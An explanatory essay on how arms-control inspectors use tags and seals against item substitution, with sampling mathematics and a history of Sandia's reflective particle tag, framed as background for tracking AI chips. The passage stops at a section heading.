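# Tags and seals in arms control, and what they teach about identifying AI chips

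## What is item substitution, and what can a tag or a seal do about it?

Arms control agreements often limit how many weapons of a certain type each side may own or where it may keep them. A missile or tank under such a limit is called a treaty-limited item. Usually the owner provides a list of its items, and inspectors from the other side or an international body compare the list with the objects. One way to defeat this check is item substitution, in which the owner presents a different object in place of the declared one so that it can use or move the declared one unseen. The substitute may be an empty container, a dummy, or an undeclared real weapon presented under the declared weapon's number. People who track AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, now face the same problem. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting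 Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an indictment that accuses three men of staging thousands of dummy servers for auditors.

Put an inspector in a storage hall, with the list in her hand and one closed missile canister in front of her. She has four separate things to find out:

- Is this the item on the list, or another one?
- Is it a genuine missile at all?
- Has anyone opened or altered it since the last visit?
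- Does the owner have more of them, which are on no list?

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The canister can have the right number and still be empty. Even if it holds a genuine missile that no one has touched for a year, there may be twenty undeclared missiles in a tunnel a few kilometres away.

### Tags and seals

A tag is a mark or feature that identifies one particular object. It may be attached to the object or be a natural irregularity in it. The simplest kinds are serial numbers and bar codes, according to *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a resource page from the nuclear security non-profit NTI. An older paper by the physicist Richard Garwin, attached to his *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement* (2001), gives the everyday example of the metal medallion riveted to the hood of a New York taxi.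 Each medallion carries a number, the city issues only a limited number of them, and a yellow car without one is not a legal cab. In 1988 permission to run a taxi was worth about $100,000, which gave people a good reason to forge a medallion or move one between cars.

A seal is a device that shows whether a container, door or piece of equipment has been opened since someone applied the seal. Roger Johnston, who ran a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tried to defeat seals, compares them with locks and burglar alarms in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006). A lock delays an intruder and an alarm summons somebody while the intruder is still there, but a seal only leaves evidence that an inspector can find afterwards, perhaps months later. Johnston objects to the word "tamper-proof" because a seal that nobody could disturb would retain no evidence of an attempt. Many seals break easily,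 and they are useful because they are hard to repair.

The evidence also has to cover the whole container, because someone could cut through the back wall and leave the seal on the door unbroken. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, therefore requires a check of the container and the fastening as well as the seal, according to its safeguards glossary.

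A tag helps show whether an item is the one listed, and a seal helps show whether anyone has opened or changed it. The seal also keeps the tag attached to the object, which matters a good deal for substitution because a tag that can be moved to another object identifies only itself. One device can sometimes do both jobs. Garwin's older paper mentions a proposal to put adhesive tape containing mica fragments, a kind of reflective particle tag, across the single assembly joint of a cruise missile canister. The pattern of reflections would identify the canister, and nobody could take the warhead out without disturbing the tape.

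Neither a tag nor a seal can establish that the missile is genuine or that there are no others. Someone has to look at the missile or measure it to establish that it is genuine, and has to search to find out whether there are others.

### What the inspector compares with what

Every check of a tag or seal compares it with an earlier record, and the first trusted record is called the reference reading. Heidi Smartt's *Status of Non-Contact Handheld Imager for Reflective Particle Tags* (2014) describes a camera that stores images of a reflective particle tag lit from four angles. An inspector later takes new images and compares them with the stored ones. Some seals made from a bundle of optical fibres work the same way. The reference is a photograph of the cut end of the bundle, and a severed or replaced bundle gives a different picture.

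An experiment on ancient seals gives some idea of how much a genuine example helps inspectors spot counterfeits. Johnston and his colleagues pressed modern brass seals into clay, took casts of the impressions in clay or beeswax, and used the casts to stamp counterfeits. Volunteers who tried to pick out the fakes were wrong nearly a third of the time. That figure does not isolate the benefit of having a genuine impression, because it pools people who could keep one beside them with people who had seen one only briefly. The shrinkage of the casts is better evidence, because it made the counterfeits smaller than the originals, by 7.5 per cent on average for wax and 9.5 per cent for clay, a difference that is easy to miss without a genuine impression alongside. Johnston adds that modern seal inspectors rarely receive a genuine example.

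A reference reading can't show whether the item was genuine at the time. If the owner had already put a dummy in the canister, every later match will only confirm that the same dummy is still there. Inspectors therefore establish that the item is genuine before they apply the tag and seal and take the reference reading, and from then on they try to keep track of the item without a gap.

Inspectors use tags and seals to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that an item is still the one measured earlier. In IAEA practice, seals and cameras cover the periods when no inspector is present, partly to reduce the need to measure the same material again. The item's identity then depends on the whole record since the measurement, so a broken seal puts it in doubt even if nothing has moved. According to the IAEA glossary, such an anomaly does not necessarily mean that anyone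 has removed material. The final way to resolve it is to verify the material itself.

### Four ways round a tag

Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin worked through these problems at the end of the Cold War, when negotiators were discussing limits on mobile missiles and on tanks in Europe. (Thomas Garwin is not the Richard Garwin of the taxi medallion.) In *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin list the requirements for a tagging system, three of which correspond to ways of cheating: counterfeiting, swapping and spoofing. They treat a fourth way of cheating, the hidden stockpile, as something that tags cannot discover.

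Counterfeiting means copying a valid tag so that a weapon over the limit appears to be permitted. Suppose the tag is a number painted on a tank. The owner paints the same number on two tanks and keeps them at different bases. An inspector at either base sees a permitted number on a real tank and has no reason to object. She could detect the copy only if she saw the same number on both tanks or could tell the original tag from the copy.

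Swapping means moving a genuine tag from one item to another. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, explain that even a tag nobody can remove from a tank's fender is of little help, because the fender itself can be unbolted. The owner could drive the tank to a secret warehouse, take off the fender, and bring it back to fit to the next tank. An identity card with a soldier's thumbprint is harder to reuse, since one card could cover a succession of soldiers only if they had "transplantable thumbs". A tank has less of an identity of its own, so it matters which part is tagged. They suggest the turret, provided that it makes up a large share of the tank's value and is hard to remove or conceal, because a limit on turrets is then a limit on tanks. The tag itself can be removable, as long as its removal is impossible to hide.

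Substitution also works in reverse, with the tag left in place and the object removed. Missiles are vulnerable to this because a tag probably could not stay on the missile's skin, for aerodynamic reasons, so it would go on the canister. A tagged canister could then carry an illegal missile out to a secret site and return to the depot empty or with a decoy inside, its authentic tag never having been removed. Fetter and Garwin propose that the parties agree to take missiles out of canisters only at designated depots, with a seal or an acoustic sensor to show whether anyone had opened a canister elsewhere.

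Later designs have the same problem. Sandia National Laboratories and Princeton University revived an idea called the Buddy Tag, which the owner keeps near a warhead instead of on it. During an inspection, the owner must produce one tag per warhead. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) concedes that the owner could swap genuine warheads for mock-ups at essentially any time and that the basic scheme would not catch it. A fuller account, *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017), says that critics repeatedly raised this point. It suggests putting seals on the containers, or taking measurements on a random sample to confirm that a warhead is there. Either would help, but both would give up some of the Buddy Tag's main appeal, which was that it left the warheads alone.

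Spoofing makes the reader register a valid tag where there is none, and is mainly a danger when inspectors read tags from a distance. Richard Garwin favoured an electronic tag that answers a numerical query with the correct number from a secret list, and he considered how a cheat might exploit it. In his example, inspectors have photographed an undeclared missile and ask for its tag's answer, which a relay box on the ground will send up by satellite. The owner passes the query to a properly tagged missile 100 kilometres away and sends that missile's answer back through the box.

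Garwin's defence is to time the tag's reply. Satellites can fix the position of the relay box to within about 15 metres, and every tag replies after a delay of exactly 100 nanoseconds. A detour of 100 kilometres each way would add about two-thirds of a millisecond, several thousand times as long as that delay, so the late reply would reveal the trick. The trick is much less of a concern when an inspector has direct access to the tag.

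The last way to evade a tagging system is to leave the tags alone and hide undeclared items. An owner could use its tagged tanks for exercises and keep an untagged stock in sheds until shortly before a war. Fetter and Garwin note that a numerical limit, unlike a total ban, lets crews train on the legal tanks, which prepares them to operate the hidden ones. With mobile missiles, a tagged missile on the road could provide cover for untagged ones travelling nearby.

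Tags cannot reveal a tank that inspectors never see, but they can stop the owner from mixing hidden tanks with declared ones. If inspectors check tags at every known factory, test range and repair depot, hidden weapons need their own covert maintenance and testing system, which costs money and brings more people into the secret. This is a serious obstacle to hiding a large missile that needs regular servicing. It is less of an obstacle for warheads, which are small. Richard Garwin thought that even a small country would have many places to put a hundred of them, such as a mine or the basement of a secure government building, though he expected that a hidden store would still need guards, records and very likely maintenance.

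### Why treaty monitoring differs from protection against theft

Companies and governments have long used tags and seals against thieves. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, argue that monitoring a treaty is almost the opposite of guarding nuclear material against theft. Someone guarding against theft owns the material and the building, and the likely enemy is an outsider or a disloyal employee with modest means and, if the guards do their work, little time alone with the material. In treaty monitoring, the possible cheat is the inspected state, which owns the items and the building, including the walls on which inspectors mount their cameras. Its staff are there every day between visits, and if they help to cheat, they are probably obeying orders. Johnston and Maerli put the state's resources at a million to a billion times those of an individual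 or small group, which is a rough figure but a fair indication of the scale.

Some ordinary security measures don't work under these conditions. Fences and guards inside the facility don't help the inspector, because they belong to the party she is checking. It is also hard to keep the equipment secret, since a host who fears espionage or accidents can insist on understanding any device that enters a sensitive site. Fetter and Garwin propose addressing that fear by supplying twice as many tags as necessary, so that the host can pick half at random and take them apart. A tag for treaty use therefore has to withstand an opponent who has dismantled thousands like it. If the host will not let foreigners handle its weapons or containers, it may also have to attach the tags and seals itself while inspectors watch.

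Richard Garwin leans toward the opposite view. Once a warhead has a tag and a seal, he writes, the verification regime has much in common with any other system for protecting and accounting for such objects, which a sensible state would want even without a treaty. He is surely right about the bookkeeping, since both systems need a current record of where each item is. The disagreement matters more for the tags and seals themselves. If a seal has worked well against thieves in a hurry at a warehouse, that is weak evidence that it would withstand a national laboratory with a year to practise on it.

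Because the owner controls the building, it also decides, in practice, whether the inspector gets in. Fetter and Garwin doubt that an inspection would ever find an untagged tank, because a cheat would always do better to invent a reason to delay or refuse the inspection. They expect that the monitoring side would have to act on more ambiguous signs, such as a postponed visit, a tag that someone has tampered with, or vehicles slipping out of a declared site.

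## Why does tagging make a limit on numbers easier to check?

Fetter and Garwin favoured tags even though they doubted that an inspector would ever catch an untagged tank. Their argument starts by comparing a ban with a limit on numbers. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Under a ban, any such missile that someone sees is a violation. If a treaty permits 500 missiles, seeing one or even forty does not show that the limit has been broken.

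Inspectors need a total to show that the owner has broken a numerical limit, and a total is hard to get for weapons that move. In an example from Fetter and Garwin, inspectors count 30 missiles at one base in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. They may have seen 120 different missiles or as few as 50. Visiting every site on the same day would give the total, but it would take a great many inspectors. It would also reveal where every missile was, which could tempt the other side to strike first.

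Tags let inspectors check a limit without counting every weapon. The parties make exactly as many tags as the number of weapons the treaty permits, and each permitted weapon gets one. Any weapon without a tag is then illegal, wherever it is and however many others exist. Fetter and Garwin describe this as turning a numerical limit into "a ban on untagged items". An inspector who finds an untagged weapon at one base doesn't need to know what is at the others. A citizen of the inspected country who wants the treaty to work could also report an untagged weapon.

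Tagging simplifies other parts of a treaty for the same reason. When an owner reports scrapping a tank, it hands back the tag, and inspectors have less need to watch the scrapping because a tank that was secretly kept would now be untagged. Fetter and Garwin think that the owner's staff could attach the tags themselves, provided that nobody can copy or move them, because each unused tag would leave one more weapon untagged. An owner might still keep a few tags in reserve to attach to whichever weapons the inspectors were about to see, so Fetter and Garwin want tags that work only if attached promptly, or that show how long they have been in place.

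A list of serial numbers would do part of this job, but it is less useful when inspectors find a weapon in the wrong place. The owner can say that the weapon moved recently and that nobody had updated the list, an excuse that the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* considers difficult to refute. A missing tag is harder to excuse. Critics raised a similar doubt about the Buddy Tag, the detached tag described earlier, asking what it added to a simple declaration. DeLand and colleagues replied that a count at one site can match that site's declaration without revealing anything about the size of the whole stockpile, whereas a tag connects each item to the permitted total.

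### The tank example

In their 1990 chapter, Fetter and Garwin quantify the advantage of tagging with a hypothetical treaty that permits 20,000 tanks, 400 at each of 50 declared sites. The owner secretly adds 10 per cent, or 40 extra tanks at each site. Every week inspectors choose two sites at random and read the tags on 40 tanks at each, a tenth of the number declared there.

Suppose first that the tags are painted numbers. The owner gives each extra tank the number of a legal tank at another site, so that no site has the same number twice. Inspectors catch the owner only if the same number turns up at both of the sites they visit that week. The chance works out as follows:

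1. One tank in eleven at each site is illegal, so 40 readings take in about 36 legal tanks and 4 illegal ones.
2. Comparing the 4 illegal numbers from the first site with the 36 legal numbers from the second gives 144 pairs. The same comparison in the other direction brings the total to 288.
3. There are 20,000 numbers, so each pair has about one chance in 20,000 of matching. Dividing 288 by 20,000 gives 0.0144, or about 1.4 per cent.
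4. The owner therefore escapes a week's inspection 98.6 per cent of the time. Multiplying 0.986 by itself 51 times, for a year of inspections, gives about 0.49, so the chance of detection in a year is about 50 per cent.

Now suppose that nobody can copy the tags, perhaps because each contains a random pattern of reflecting flakes. None of the extra tanks has a valid tag, so finding any one of them proves the violation. The chance that a tank picked at random is legal is 10/11, and the chance that 40 in a row are legal is (10/11)⁴⁰, or about 0.022. Inspectors who check 40 tanks in one visit to one site therefore have a 98 per cent chance of catching the owner.

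This calculation assumes the inspectors might pick the same tank twice. Real inspectors would sample 40 different tanks out of the 440, which raises the result only from 97.8 to 98.2 per cent.

The comparison slightly understates how well painted numbers work, because it counts only matches between two sites visited in the same week. If inspectors kept every number they had read, and no tank ever changed site, possible matches would accumulate and the chance of detection would pass 50 per cent in about the sixth week. That is still much slower than tagging, which takes one visit. But a number seen at one base in March and at another in May may belong to a single tank that has been transferred, so the comparison's slower figure is reasonable for an army that moves its tanks and does not report where they are.

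A more serious assumption is that the owner spreads the extra tanks evenly. Dresher (1962), of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, pointed out in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* that a cheat may tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. Suppose the owner puts all 2,000 extra tanks at five of the 50 sites. A visit to one random site then has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching any of them. At two sites a week, inspectors would need about eleven weeks for a 90 per cent chance of detection. That is much longer than the single visit needed when the tanks are spread evenly, but still far better than inspectors could do with painted numbers.

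### What a random sample can establish

The tank calculation is one case of a general rule, which the National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons* (2005) sets out for warhead inspections. If a fraction F of the items is in violation and inspectors choose n items at random, the chance P that the sample contains at least one bad item is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

The approximation is good when the sample is less than about a tenth of the total. For larger samples there is an exact formula, in which N is the total number of items and M the number in violation:

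P = 1 − [(N − M)! (N − n)!] / [(N − M − n)! N!]

The total number of items does not appear in the approximate formula, so a sample of a given size works almost as well on 50,000 items as on 5,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a violation, inspectors need to sample 22 items if 10 per cent of the stock is bad, 45 if 5 per cent is bad, and 230 if 1 per cent is bad. Doubling the sample raises the chance to 99 per cent, because the one-in-ten chance of missing every bad item is multiplied by itself.

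Sampling is therefore good at finding large violations and poor at finding small ones. If only one item among 20,000 is bad, the exact formula for the chance of finding it reduces to n/N, the share of items inspected, so inspectors would have to examine 18,000 items for a 90 per cent chance. Missing a single item may be a problem if it is a nuclear warhead, but not if it is a tank.

A 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation also differs from 90 per cent confidence that there is none. In an example from the National Academies, a country has 500 missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 100 of them. Inspecting ten missiles at random has an 89.5 per cent chance of exposing the violation. If the inspectors find nothing, a government that began 90 per cent confident of compliance can be about 99 per cent confident. By the same calculation, a government that began only 10 per cent confident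 would reach about 51 per cent. However good the tags are, a suspicious government will need many more clean inspections to become confident of compliance.

### The mobile missile example

Tanks at a declared site are in a known place, but Fetter and Garwin also considered missiles that move around a large deployment area. In their example, the owner has 100 untagged missiles in such an area. Four times a year, inspectors may search a randomly chosen 1 per cent of it, and they have a 20 per cent chance of spotting each missile in the part they search.

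The chance of finding a particular untagged missile on a particular visit is 0.01 times 0.2, or 0.002. Over two years there are eight visits and 100 untagged missiles, which gives 800 such chances. The probability that inspectors find none is 0.998⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.20, so they have about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one. The number of legal missiles makes no difference, because inspectors check their tags and move on. Without tags, inspectors who found a missile could not tell from it whether the owner had too many.

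This result depends on the missiles being scattered. If the owner kept all 100 together, eight visits would have only about an 8 per cent chance of finding them. Keeping them together would defeat much of the purpose of making them mobile, since an enemy could destroy them all at once, but an owner hiding them in peacetime might accept that risk.

### Hidden stockpiles

Both examples concern weapons in places where inspectors may go. A cheat can keep its extra weapons elsewhere, and inspectors cannot find those by checking tags. Fetter and Garwin's answer, mentioned earlier, is that tag checks at the declared sites would force the cheat to run a second, secret supply and repair chain.

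The size of this burden depends on what the weapon needs. A new type of missile needs flight tests, which satellites can observe. Under a tagging agreement, the owner would have to show that each missile it tested came from the tagged stock. An untested missile is much less useful to a cheat. Fetter and Garwin add that a hidden stock has to be a sizable fraction of the permitted one before it matters militarily, so the secret depots would probably be large. An accident such as a train crash could also reveal the hidden weapons to the public.

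This reply relies on deterrence, since it gives inspectors no new way to search. It is fairly persuasive for missiles but less so for tanks, which can sit in a shed for years. Here the comparison with a total ban overstates the advantage of tags, because a numerical limit, unlike a ban, leaves in place the training, testing and repair work that can serve as cover for illegal weapons.

For nuclear warheads the reply is weaker still. The National Academies estimate that a house-size building could hold hundreds. The owner could move them in ordinary commercial vans and replace their batteries and tritium, a radioactive gas that decays over time, without attracting attention. Satellites would probably miss such a store, and the surest way to find it would be a leak from someone who knew about it. The argument about military significance also weakens as the limits fall, because a tenth of 100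 warheads would fit in a garage, while a tenth of 20,000 tanks would fill a very large depot.

Tags do help once a leak has led inspectors to the garage, because a warhead without a valid tag is direct evidence of a violation, which the owner cannot dismiss as a clerical error.

### What the treaty limits, and which part carries the tag

The rule that an untagged item proves a violation works only if everyone agrees on what counts as an item. Fetter and Garwin illustrate this with a limit on soldiers, each of whom would carry an identity card as a tag. The 1989 chapter suggests that, in times of tension, soldiers might also have to wear a mark on their foreheads in temporarily indelible ink. If an inspector meets someone in uniform with an automatic weapon and no card, the host may say that he is a customs officer. Tags can't resolve whether he counts as a soldier, so the parties would have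 to agree on a definition that does.

A limit on tanks is easier to check because tanks have no civilian use. A limit on nuclear cruise missiles is harder to check because the nuclear and conventional versions look nearly identical. In peacetime, a tag with a built-in radiation sensor might show that a supposedly conventional missile had a nuclear warhead, but it could not stop the owner from changing the warheads when a war began. Fetter and Garwin suggest restricting the missile's design to prevent a quick conversion.

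Once the parties have defined the item, they must decide where the tag goes. It belongs on a part that the weapon cannot do without and that the owner cannot easily replace or hide, as the earlier example of the tank's fender and turret shows. Fetter and Garwin choose the gun barrel for an artillery piece and the engine block for an armoured personnel carrier. They think tagging the jet engines would probably be enough for combat aircraft. This seems optimistic, because air forces change engines during maintenance and keep spares, so the agreement would also need rules for engine changes and spares. A helicopter has no obvious external part to tag, so inspectors might have to open the housing now and then to check a tag on the motor.

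The essential part is often the one the owner least wants foreigners to touch. Jordan, in *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*, notes that properly applying a conventional tag, and reading it later, would require direct access to a major element of the weapon. That is very difficult when a missile is in a silo or a climate-controlled canister. The Buddy Tag avoided this problem because it was not attached to the weapon, but that left the owner free to substitute a mock-up.

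### Espionage, cost and false alarms

An owner will also refuse a tag that helps an enemy find its weapons. A radio beacon on every tank would let satellites count them, but it might also guide an attack. Fetter and Garwin considered letting the owner switch the beacons off in a crisis, but noted that this could worsen the crisis because the other side might take the silence as preparation for war. They preferred beacons that transmit at random times, about once every ten days. If each aircraft moved daily, the other side would know the location of only a tenth of them at any time.

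Even a tag without a transmitter can reveal too much if it has a unique number. Inspectors who see the same missile repeatedly can trace its movements, and if they find it at a repair depot, they learn something about its reliability. One remedy is a tag that shows only that the weapon is permitted. But if all the tags are identical, the owner can destroy a few to learn how they work and then forge more.

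Another remedy is to keep the numbers and hide the list. Fetter and Garwin imagined a neutral judge who would hold the list and answer only yes or no to questions such as whether tank 1197 may be in zone 2. Cryptography can do much of the judge's work, as the National Academies explain:

- For each weapon, the owner writes a record of its number and location, adds some random characters, and computes a digest, a short string that depends on every character of the record.
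- It gives the inspectors all the digests and keeps the records. The inspectors cannot work out a record from its digest, and the owner cannot later invent a different record with the same digest.
- The inspectors pick a digest, the owner reveals that record, and the inspectors recompute the digest and go to see the weapon.

The owner has then committed itself to a complete list while disclosing only the lines that the inspectors sample.

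Fetter and Garwin worried less about cost. The negotiations on conventional forces in Europe covered more than 140,000 tanks, guns, armoured vehicles and aircraft. Even if each tag cost $15,000, as much as a new car at the time, the total would be about $2 billion, compared with the hundreds of billions spent on the forces every year. Their earlier chapter suggests that the hardware might acceptably cost a few per cent of the weapon's price. It also estimates that an alternative for mobile missiles, fencing ten deployment areas with sensors, would take at least 2,000 kilometres of fence at perhaps $1 million a kilometre, and that the complete system would cost billions. These are rough estimates for systems that nobody had built, but they make it unlikely that price alone would rule out tags.

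False alarms are a bigger problem. If one untagged tank proves a violation, one misread tag looks like proof too. In the tank example, inspectors read 80 tags a week, or about 4,000 a year, so an instrument that wrongly rejected one genuine tag in a thousand would produce about four false violations a year. Fetter and Garwin also feared that an owner might cause false alarms on purpose. Once the other side was used to them, the owner could move real untagged weapons and blame the alarm on another fault.

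Reading a tag several times can reduce the error rate. *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence* (Kütt, Philippe and colleagues, 2014) describes a procedure for warhead measurements that would also suit tags. In its example, a single test wrongly fails 5 per cent of genuine items and wrongly passes 5 per cent of fakes. Inspectors repeat the test, accepting an item at its third pass and rejecting it at its fourth failure. This keeps the chance of rejecting a genuine item below 0.1 per cent and the chance of accepting a fake below 1 per cent, with an average of just over three tests for each genuine item. The calculation assumes that errors are random from one test to the next, but a genuine tag with a deep scratch may fail every time.

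A missing tag is clear proof of cheating, but such a clear standard can also hurt the side that relies on it, because a cheat can always put off the inspection. Fetter and Garwin worried that, once a tagging system existed, the world might accept only an untagged weapon as evidence, and a careful cheat would never let an inspector see one.

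## What makes a tag hard to copy or to move?

In the tank example, inspectors had a 98 per cent chance of catching the cheat in one visit, assuming nobody could copy a tag or move it to another tank. By 1989, Sandia National Laboratories had a prototype tag meant to meet both conditions. This reflective particle tag was a patch of clear plastic full of shiny mineral flakes. American negotiators demonstrated it to the Soviet delegation that year.

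How much protection a tag needs depends on who might attack it. Keith Tolk, who worked on the reflective particle tag at Sandia, advises designers in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (1992) to ask first what a forged tag would be worth to the adversary, and how long the adversary would have to work on the original. He thought that for some systems an adversary might spend several million dollars on each forgery. A simple tag is enough for an object under constant, reliable supervision, but a treaty tag needs more protection because it stays for years in the hands of the party that might cheat.

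### Bauder's four principles

Don Bauder, who started this work at Sandia, developed four principles about copying, which Tolk sets out:

1. Anyone with identical technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design. Counterfeit holograms on credit cards from Hong Kong had recently demonstrated this.
2. A forger can duplicate any surface feature. There is a limit to the detail, but it lies beyond any magnification that inspectors could practically use in the field.
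3. A forger can duplicate any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated it is.
4. The hardest pattern to copy is a multidimensional one that random processes have produced.

The fourth principle doesn't rule out copying. Tolk adds that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag of this kind, but this is evidence only about attempts made by 1992.

Randomness makes a tag hard to copy because there is no design to steal. A printer can make a second hologram from the same master, but stirring the same flakes into resin again produces a different pattern. Depth also helps because each flake has a tilt as well as a position, so different flakes shine into the camera when the light comes from a different side. A photograph of the tag would show the same spots wherever the light came from. A forger would have to place thousands of flakes, each at the right spot and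 angle.

None of this stops someone from moving the genuine tag. Tolk thinks the best protection is an intrinsic tag, a feature of the object's own material, because moving it would mean moving the material. (Computer scientists have since looked for such features in graphics processors.) If the object has no suitable feature, he recommends making the glue part of the random pattern, so that peeling off the tag destroys it.

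### How inspectors apply and read the tag

The flakes are micaceous hematite, an iron oxide that breaks into flat, mirror-like pieces. Tolk explains that Sandia chose it mainly because the pieces' irregular shapes add detail that an inspector can check and a forger must reproduce. Flakes of aluminium-coated plastic would be enough against a less determined opponent. Merkle, Horak and colleagues report in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (2010) that the original mixture was 72 per cent hematite and 28 per cent resin by weight. When the old supply of hematite needed replacing, they got more from the same ore deposit and had it ground to match. The new flakes averaged 177 micrometres across, about twice the thickness of a sheet of paper.

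To apply the tag, someone marks out a patch about 7 centimetres by 2 on the object, daubs on the mixture and partly hardens it with a portable ultraviolet lamp. They then add a clear protective coat and cure the whole tag with the lamp. The resin has to be thick enough to hold the flakes in place while it is wet, and stable enough afterwards that they never shift. It also has to stick to the surface so firmly that it crumbles if anyone tries to remove it.

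Pull tests suggest that the resin does crumble. In *Tagging RDT&E*, the final report of a large American test programme, Hill, Dressel and colleagues (1994) found that tags tended to break apart well before they separated from the surface. Merkle and colleagues later tried a two-part epoxy, which also usually broke within the tag. The exception was painted steel at −50 °C, where the paint came off the metal. This is a potential weakness, because a tag that comes away whole with the paint might be glued to something else.

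Hill and colleagues describe how the reader of around 1990 worked:

1. The operator lines up the cross hairs in the reader with marks on the tag. Tolk puts the permissible error at about a millimetre, since a larger one changes the pattern of reflections significantly.
2. Twenty small lamps come on one after another, each at a different angle, and a video camera takes a picture under each.
3. The computer keeps only the brightest 1 per cent of the points in each picture. This removes the background and leaves the reflections from the flakes.
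4. It aligns each picture with the stored picture taken under the same lamp when the tag was new. White squares on the tag bring the two to within about one pixel. The computer then tries small shifts and turns and keeps the best fit.
5. It gives each of the 20 pairs a score from 0 to 100 and takes the median.
6. If the median reaches a set threshold, the computer accepts the tag as the original one.

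The score treats each picture as a long list of brightness values. If aᵢ is the brightness of point i in the old picture and bᵢ its brightness in the new one, then

score = 100 × Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Two identical pictures score 100, and two pictures with no bright points in common score 0. Doubling the brightness of one picture doesn't change the score, so a slightly stronger lamp won't affect the result. Tolk describes a simpler method that Sandia also used, which subtracts one picture from the other and measures how much light is left.

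Early tag readers had no computer, so inspectors took instant photographs and compared them by eye with older prints. The prints looked like a starry sky, and experienced operators matched the "constellations" very reliably. But they could not always tell whether a constellation had shifted slightly, as it might in a careful forgery. Ordinary 35-millimetre film recorded much finer detail, but inspectors had to develop it before comparing the images, and by then the owner could have moved the suspect missile.

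The computer compares only patterns of light, so the inspector also looks at the tag through a small microscope. She checks that the flakes have the right size and shape and seem to be the right material, that the reflections come from them, and that nobody has cut or lifted the tag. According to Tolk, this field inspection becomes much simpler if inspectors may take a few randomly chosen tags home for laboratory analysis, because that threat would deter most forgers.

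### How close does a match have to be?

Two readings of the same tag are never identical, because the reading device sits slightly differently each time and dirt, scratches and cold alter the picture. Any threshold for how similar two readings must be to count as a match therefore allows two kinds of error. An inspector may accept a different tag as the original (false acceptance) or reject the original (false rejection). Raising the threshold makes false acceptance rarer and false rejection more common.

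The Defense Nuclear Agency, which was in charge of developing the Pentagon's verification technology, wanted each type of error to occur less than once in a million readings. At that rate, the tank inspectors in the earlier example would report one false violation in 250 years.

The agency's contractor, BDM, worked out the threshold from readings taken in September and October 1991. A median score of 20.6 gave a predicted false rejection rate of exactly one in a million. The predicted false acceptance rate at that threshold was about 3.5 × 10⁻²², far below the target. Doubling the threshold to 41.2 would have made false acceptance rarer still but raised false rejection to one in a thousand. The 20.6 threshold is just above the scores that BDM treated as typical for different tags in related tests (less than 20) and well below those it treated as typical for the same tag (63 or more).

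Rates as low as 10⁻²² are too small to observe directly. They come from fitting a curve to a much smaller number of readings and extending it far beyond them. More importantly, they apply to tags that differ by chance, whereas a cheat would present a tag made to resemble the original.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all the bright spots are equally bright and that the genuine tag and the forgery have the same number of them. The score is then the percentage of spots that coincide, so a forgery would pass if about a fifth of its spots were in the right place under each of about half of the 20 lamps. That may still be beyond anyone's ability with flakes this small, but it is much easier than making an exact copy, so the microscope check is essential.

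### The test programme of 1989 to 1993

The Defense Nuclear Agency hired BDM in September 1989 to turn laboratory tags into equipment that inspectors could use. By the time the contract ended in May 1993, it had grown from $3.9 million to $11 million and covered about 170,000 hours of work. About $1.7 million of the $11 million went to the reflective particle tag.

BDM held the first operational test at Albuquerque from 1 to 7 November 1990. Participants made tags on samples of missile materials and read them at a workbench, then on mock-ups of missiles in sunlight, indoor light, darkness and cold. The predicted rate of false acceptance was about two in 100 million. False rejection was too frequent, especially in extreme cold, and direct sunlight spoiled some pictures. The readers also differed, and a tag usually scored higher on the one that had taken its reference reading. This could be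 a nuisance under a real treaty, because an inspector who returns after five years may well bring a different reader.

At about −29 °C, the reader's batteries ran flat before it had warmed up. The planners gave up on portable power and proposed negotiating a rule that the inspected side must supply the electricity. The reader would then have depended on the inspected side's cooperation, and that side could have used a power cut as another excuse for delay.

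Separate tests exposed the tags to salt fog and fungus. Tags on missile composites such as Kevlar had no significant problems, but on steel and aluminium the metal corroded around the tag and the scores fell by more than 15 points. The application kit was also hard to transport because it contained methyl alcohol, which American commercial airlines refused to carry. BDM recommended sending it to the Soviet Union on military flights.

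In April 1991 the Pentagon's acquisition office ordered BDM to stop developing the tag. BDM and Sandia were already modifying two of the ten readers, and they finished that work. The changes included steadier feet, a better shield against daylight and a small test tag inside the lens cap for checking the reader. The readings behind the 20.6 threshold came from a reader with these improvements.

Sandia meanwhile changed the tag itself. The second version used a blend of two resins, which made it easier to apply and quicker to cure. It also gave brighter reflections and was harder to tamper with. BDM included it in another operational test in April 1992, with a new reader connected to its computer by a 150-foot cable. The test report judged the second version an improvement. However, the eight participants were all BDM employees rather than treaty inspectors, though they had not worked on the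 new reader. Neither the armed services nor the government's inspection agency could spare anyone. Hill and colleagues themselves call the participation of field personnel "invaluable and irreplaceable".

The agency put all ten original readers into storage with their software and documents. Hill and colleagues describe the readers as fully functional and suitable for field use after minor modifications to the eight that BDM had not upgraded. But their detailed estimate allows about six months to finish the prototypes, including work on electrical interference, a software check and another operational test. The United States therefore had a working tag by 1993 that was not quite finished.

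### Why the rival designs stalled

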